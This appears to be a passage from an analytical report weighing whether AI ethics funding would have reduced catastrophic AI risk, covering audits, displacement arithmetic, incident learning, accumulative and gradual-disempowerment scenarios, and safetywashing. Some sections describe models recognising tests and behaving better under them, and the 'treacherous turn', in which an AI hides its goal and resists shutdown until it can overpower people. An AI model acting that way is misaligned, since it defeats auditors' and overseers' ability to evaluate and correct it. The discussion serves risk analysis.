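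The investigation is a good example of catastrophic-risk funders paying for outside scrutiny of a company whose AI has caused harm, which AI ethics researchers have long wanted. It was possible partly because there was an incident to investigate, but auditors who want to prevent a catastrophe have to work before one happens.

### Rare failures and models that recognise a test

Auditors can find common faults with few tests. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of cases, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, so 13 portraits of them would probably have been enough to reveal an error. A fault that occurs once in a million requests would take about three million tests to find with the same probability, yet a service handling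 a billion requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

Even three million tests would not be enough unless they resembled real use. A catastrophe might require a skilled attacker, a new ability in the model and a broken safeguard together, and the tests may never have combined all three. Auditors can instead measure abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how much a model helps with biological weapons. But they have no record of past AI catastrophes to show which scores are dangerous. The 0.8 threshold in hiring, though only a rule of thumb, developed through US regulations and court cases about real employers.

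One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that early ones could simply spell out the arguments implicit in today's model cards and safety frameworks. It recommends that developers commit to withholding future systems until their safety cases pass an internal review, and that they share them with governments and other outsiders. A critic could then challenge a specific step in the argument without waiting for a disaster. But if the only review were internal, the company would be judging its own argument, and Raji and colleagues warn against relying on that.

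A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Organisations do something similar. At 205 hospitals in England, patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. One study found that unannounced inspections gave inspectors better information about care in nursing homes. It is harder to test a language model without warning, because the wording of a test may give it away. This problem didn't arise in *Gender Shades*, because a face classifier processes a test portrait like any other.

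Karvonen and Marks's hiring study shows how much realistic conditions can matter. An auditor who used only a prompt without a real company's details would have missed most of the bias, whether or not the models recognised the prompt as a test.

White-box access may help because an auditor could use it to look for a difference between a model's activations during tests and during real work, much as Karvonen and Marks found a direction in activations that tracked race. Such a difference would suggest that the model can distinguish tests from real work, but the auditor would still need evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test.

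## Would funding AI ethics research have reduced catastrophic risk?

Some AI ethics research would probably have reduced catastrophic risk, but most of it would have done less per dollar than direct safety work. The research most likely to have helped includes outside audits, investigations of failures in systems already in use, and studies of how people might lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Measuring one product's error rates is much less likely to have helped. These are judgements, because nobody has measured how much a grant in either field reduces the risk.

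### Comparing two dollars

A funder can compare what one extra dollar does in each field. Part of a grant's effect would often have come about anyway because someone else would have paid. That part is called displacement, and only the undisplaced share is the funder's own contribution. For a funder who cares only about catastrophe, an ethics dollar also loses value to the extent that the work has no bearing on one. The value of an ethics dollar relative to a safety dollar is therefore:

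ratio = [(1 − dₑ) × r × pₑ] ÷ [(1 − dₛ) × pₛ]

Here d is displacement, r is the relevance of the ethics work to catastrophe, and p is productivity, or how much good research a dollar buys. The letters e and s stand for ethics and safety. The formula counts all safety work as fully relevant, which favors safety. In the invented examples below, productivity is the same in both fields and cancels out.

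| Ethics work | Ethics displacement | Relevance | Safety displacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Audit work | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Audit work, with more safety donors | 20% | 50% | 70% | 1.33 |

The first ratio is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16, so the typical ethics project reduces catastrophic risk about one-sixth as much as a safety project does for the same money. The ratio excludes the ethics project's benefit to people whom AI harms now, which is usually the main reason to fund it.

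The two fields break even when relevance equals the undisplaced share in safety divided by the undisplaced share in ethics. The break-even relevance is 62.5% if safety displacement is 50%, and 37.5% if it is 70%. Differences in productivity would also change the result. If the smaller field were 3.5 times as productive, as the logarithmic rule might imply from the gap in philanthropy in 2025, the typical project's ratio would rise from 0.16 to 0.56.

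The calculation treats displaced money as lost, which is often wrong. If Coefficient Giving pays for a safety project that another donor would have supported, that donor can fund a different project. Suppose the other project is half as good. With 50% displacement, a dollar for safety then has 75% of its full effect instead of 50%, and the ratio for audits falls from 0.8 to 0.53. With 70% displacement, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 0.62. Audits overtake safety research in the last row only if the other donors have nothing nearly as useful to fund.

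### Which of these numbers could evidence narrow?

Displacement is the easiest to measure. A researcher could follow applicants a funder narrowly rejected and count how many did the same work with other funding. If 50 out of 100 did, displacement would be about 50%.

Without that kind of study, people can disagree completely about a single large grant. Campos and Schiff describe the argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said it had made the world more dangerous by helping the company speed up AI progress. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money from others, so the grant caused almost none of that harm. They added that it may have given Open Philanthropy more say in the company's approach to safety.

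Relevance is much harder to measure. Environmental funders can check water quality or carbon emissions, as Campos and Schiff point out, but nobody can learn from repeated human extinctions. Reasonable people might put the relevance of a fairness project anywhere between 1% and 50%, which would change the ratio fiftyfold, while raising safety displacement from 50% to 70% increases it by only two-thirds. Most of the disagreement is therefore about relevance, which depends on how the ethics work is supposed to help.

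### Learning from failures in use

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that safety researchers should learn from systems that have failed in the real world. Their examples are products that fit three of the problems listed by Amodei and colleagues.

A fatal car crash illustrates safe exploration, the problem of harm done while a system learns. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify the woman, who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the operator, who was there to take over, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how their operators behaved, but rarely did. Federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

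In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Safety researchers have worked on "safe interruptibility", which means that a person can always stop the machine. The Tesla had this feature, but it didn't prevent the crash because the driver had come to rely on Autopilot and didn't override it.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug worked extremely well in 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Watson would not have changed its advice based on four cases.

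Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is Netflix, which exposed subscribers' viewing records through a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue that companies sometimes know about a side effect and accept it because it falls on less powerful people. Amodei and colleagues' list covers accidents, so it excludes harms that a company foresees and tolerates.

The two car crashes are more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than most fairness findings are. An AI company could have a reliable way to shut down a dangerous model and still fail to use it, because nobody is watching the alerts or because staff trust the model too much. More technical research on shutdown wouldn't fix either problem. But Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to illustrate their point, and those cases can't show how often organisations are to blame. Better software might also have prevented both crashes,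 however careless the people were.

Learning from failures works only if people survive them, the small failures resemble the large one, and someone keeps records. AI developers had no formal way to learn from one another's mistakes, so *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which collects safety and fairness failures together. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's risks.

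Other donors might have paid for much of this work. Humanity AI's pooled fund now supports AI Now and the Partnership on AI, which is involved in the incident database. If displacement for such projects were 60% instead of 20%, the ratio for a project with 50% relevance would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Methods that carry over

A method developed to prevent present harms may later help with worse ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives interpretability as an example. Researchers who worried about social harms wanted models whose decisions people could understand, and safety researchers now study the inner workings of far more complex models. Similarly, the biased-hiring experiment gave safety researchers a realistic test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals its motives.

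Neither example shows that more money for fairness would have sped up safety research. Kasirzadeh herself writes that researchers still have to identify what existing ethical frameworks lack before they can deal with catastrophic risk.

Fairness methods lack a way to handle a system that tries to mislead its examiners. Häggström describes a fear that Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". Almost any goal would give a highly capable AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If people would stop it once they knew its goal, it would also have a reason to hide that goal until it could overpower them. Häggström admits that this reasoning is less certain than a mathematical theorem, but thinks it has held up well under criticism.

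An auditor who compared error rates between men and women would learn almost nothing about whether an AI system was deceptive. The system could treat everyone equally during and after the audit while preparing to take control. A funder worried mainly about deception would therefore be right to rate the relevance of most fairness research closer to 10% than 50%. Audit work rates higher because independent examiners and access to a model's internals are useful in testing for both bias and deception.

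### Catastrophe by accumulation

Fairness research looks more relevant if a catastrophe could grow out of present harms. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals have taken over household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

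AI ethics researchers study many of these background conditions, but some matter more to the outcome than others. Kasirzadeh says in a note that not all social risks have existential implications. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling but would end in much the same way without it. The cyberattack matters more to the ending, and safety funders already pay for work on security.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered.

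How far small harms accumulate depends on how well societies repair them. Suppose AI adds 2 units of strain a year, and a society repairs 20% of its total strain each year. The strain levels off at 10 units, where repairs match the added strain. If the harms weaken institutions so that they repair only 10%, the strain rises towards 20. If the society breaks at 15, research that cut the added strain by a tenth would only delay the collapse, because the total would still rise towards 18. A 30% cut would prevent the collapse by keeping the total below 14. So a small ethics programme might delay a collapse but not prevent it, unless other people reduced the strain too.

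In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the damage. He thinks people would notice what was happening and organise against it. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and expects them to weaken. But she doesn't estimate how likely that is, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

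Jedlička's alternative also carries some risk. He argues that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. If he is right, research on how people interpret and resist AI would be relevant to catastrophic risk, though few fairness audits would be.

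### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose influence over economies and governments, without a rogue AI or a sudden collapse. The paper argues that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Governments depend on taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces, people would lose this leverage even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

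Fixing the problem in one place can move it somewhere else. For example, a state could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. People could buy food again, but they would depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

This argument challenges Karnofsky's view that gradual job losses would leave time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues think the change would weaken the workers, voters and governments who would have to respond. Companies could also use their growing profits to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's doubts apply here too, since workers and voters might fight back while they still had some power.

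Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. They expect the work to require economics, sociology and political science. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing such a risk would be social, including controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure everyone's basic needs are met.

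Research on labour, democratic accountability and corporate power is closely related to this subject, and AI Now already does some of it. Research on unequal treatment is less related. For example, removing every bias from hiring software wouldn't help applicants if companies stopped hiring people.

### Would grants have won allies?

Grants for AI ethics might also have helped indirectly, by giving safety advocates more political support. One commenter on an effective altruism forum imagined a council where 30% of the members worry about present harms and 30% about extinction. Neither group can pass a law alone, but together they have a majority.

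Campos and Schiff think AI ethics groups were much more natural allies for the safety movement than the AI companies it formed close ties with. They also draw lessons from animal welfare campaigns. Henry Spira, an early campaigner, threatened the reputations of companies such as Revlon with advertisements and demonstrations while he negotiated with their employees over specific changes. Radical demands can also make moderate ones look reasonable, although studies have found that this sometimes backfires. Ethics groups might have put public pressure on AI companies while safety researchers used their contacts inside them.

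However, a research grant is an indirect way to build a campaign. A grant to study errors in welfare software produces a paper, and the researcher may not want to protest outside an AI company. According to Campos and Schiff, social ties, a shared ideology, political opportunities and resources help coalitions form. Grants provide resources, and joint projects might have created some ties. But the two fields also lacked a shared outlook, which money can't easily create.

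Participants in the forum argument disagreed about what would have built trust. One thought effective altruists could easily have shown solidarity by supporting Timnit Gebru when she lost her job at Google. Another doubted that kind words would change much, and said anyone who wanted to fund work on present harms had to show that the money would do more good there than in other causes. A third asked whether the funding would be meant to support the research or to win the researchers' sympathy. Researchers who suspected that a funder was trying to buy their support might well trust it less.

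A coalition can also dilute its members' aims. Suppose a strict safety law has a 20% chance of passing, and a coalition raises the chance to 30% but halves the law's benefit. The expected benefit falls from 20% to 15% of what the strict law would achieve. At these odds, the coalition is worthwhile only if the weakened law keeps more than two-thirds of the strict law's benefit.

Häggström cites two preliminary studies which suggest that attention to AI safety can help AI ethics. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after warnings about extinction made the news, though other events in AI that year could also explain the increase. The other found that people who had heard about safety concerns became more supportive of action on ethics problems. Both studies are about safety helping ethics, but a safety funder looking for allies would need evidence that ethics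 work also helps safety.

### Does safety money always buy safety?

Some of the money spent on safety may also have done little to reduce catastrophic risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests with their general knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the tests closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

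If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, then capability statistically accounts for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in its scores. The scores may still be correct, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But companies were going to make their models more capable anyway, so a donor who paid for better scores on that benchmark would mostly have paid for improvements that would have happened without the donation.

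This counts as high displacement in the formula, but it doesn't free any other donor's money for a second safety project. If 70% of the improvement would have come from ordinary progress in AI, the ratio for audit work really would be 1.33.

*Safetywashing* recommends defining AI safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress. A funder could apply that standard to both fields by looking for benchmarks on which equally capable models get very different scores. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, commercial models did no better than open ones, which hints that this bias doesn't automatically disappear as models improve, but they tested too few models to settle the matter. The 2024 correlations are also old, so a funder would need to recalculate them for current models before relying on any benchmark.

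Ethics researchers have their own criticisms of benchmarks. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that benchmarks help shape what models appear to be, and that those that prescribe correct behaviour can favour one culture's values. She developed a test that compares the spread of a model's answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and freedom. Her method could help a funder see whose values a safety benchmark rewards, which the benchmark's correlation with capability can't show.

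### Which ethics work would have been worth funding?

The answer varies so much by type of work that a single figure for AI ethics would be misleading. The judgements below cover only catastrophic risk.

| Kind of work | How it might help | Main doubt | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit access and independence | Lets outsiders check powerful models | Other donors might have paid | Strong |
| Investigations of real failures | Show why people neglect safeguards | A catastrophe may not resemble past failures | Strong |
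| Labour, democracy and corporate power | Could help people keep their influence | People may resist successfully anyway | Moderate |
| Surveillance and disinformation | Could keep institutions able to respond | A small programme may only cause a delay | Moderate |
| Error rates in one product | Provide test cases and some methods | Say little about deception | Weak |
| Grants intended to win allies | Could bring votes for safety laws | May not create trust | Unknown |

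Safety had few donors in 2015, so displacement in that field was probably lower than it is now. If displacement had been 20% in both fields, the ratio would have equalled the relevance of the ethics work, which is 0.5 for audits and 0.1 for a typical project. Displacement, like neglectedness, therefore favoured safety more strongly in 2015 than it does now.

Even then, the early funders could have split their money between the fields. The best audit project they passed over was competing with the weakest safety project they funded, which may have been much less productive than the average safety project. If it was half as productive as that average, the ratio in 2015 would have been 1.0 for an average audit project and higher for an unusually good one. For a typical fairness study, the ratio would still have been only 0.2.
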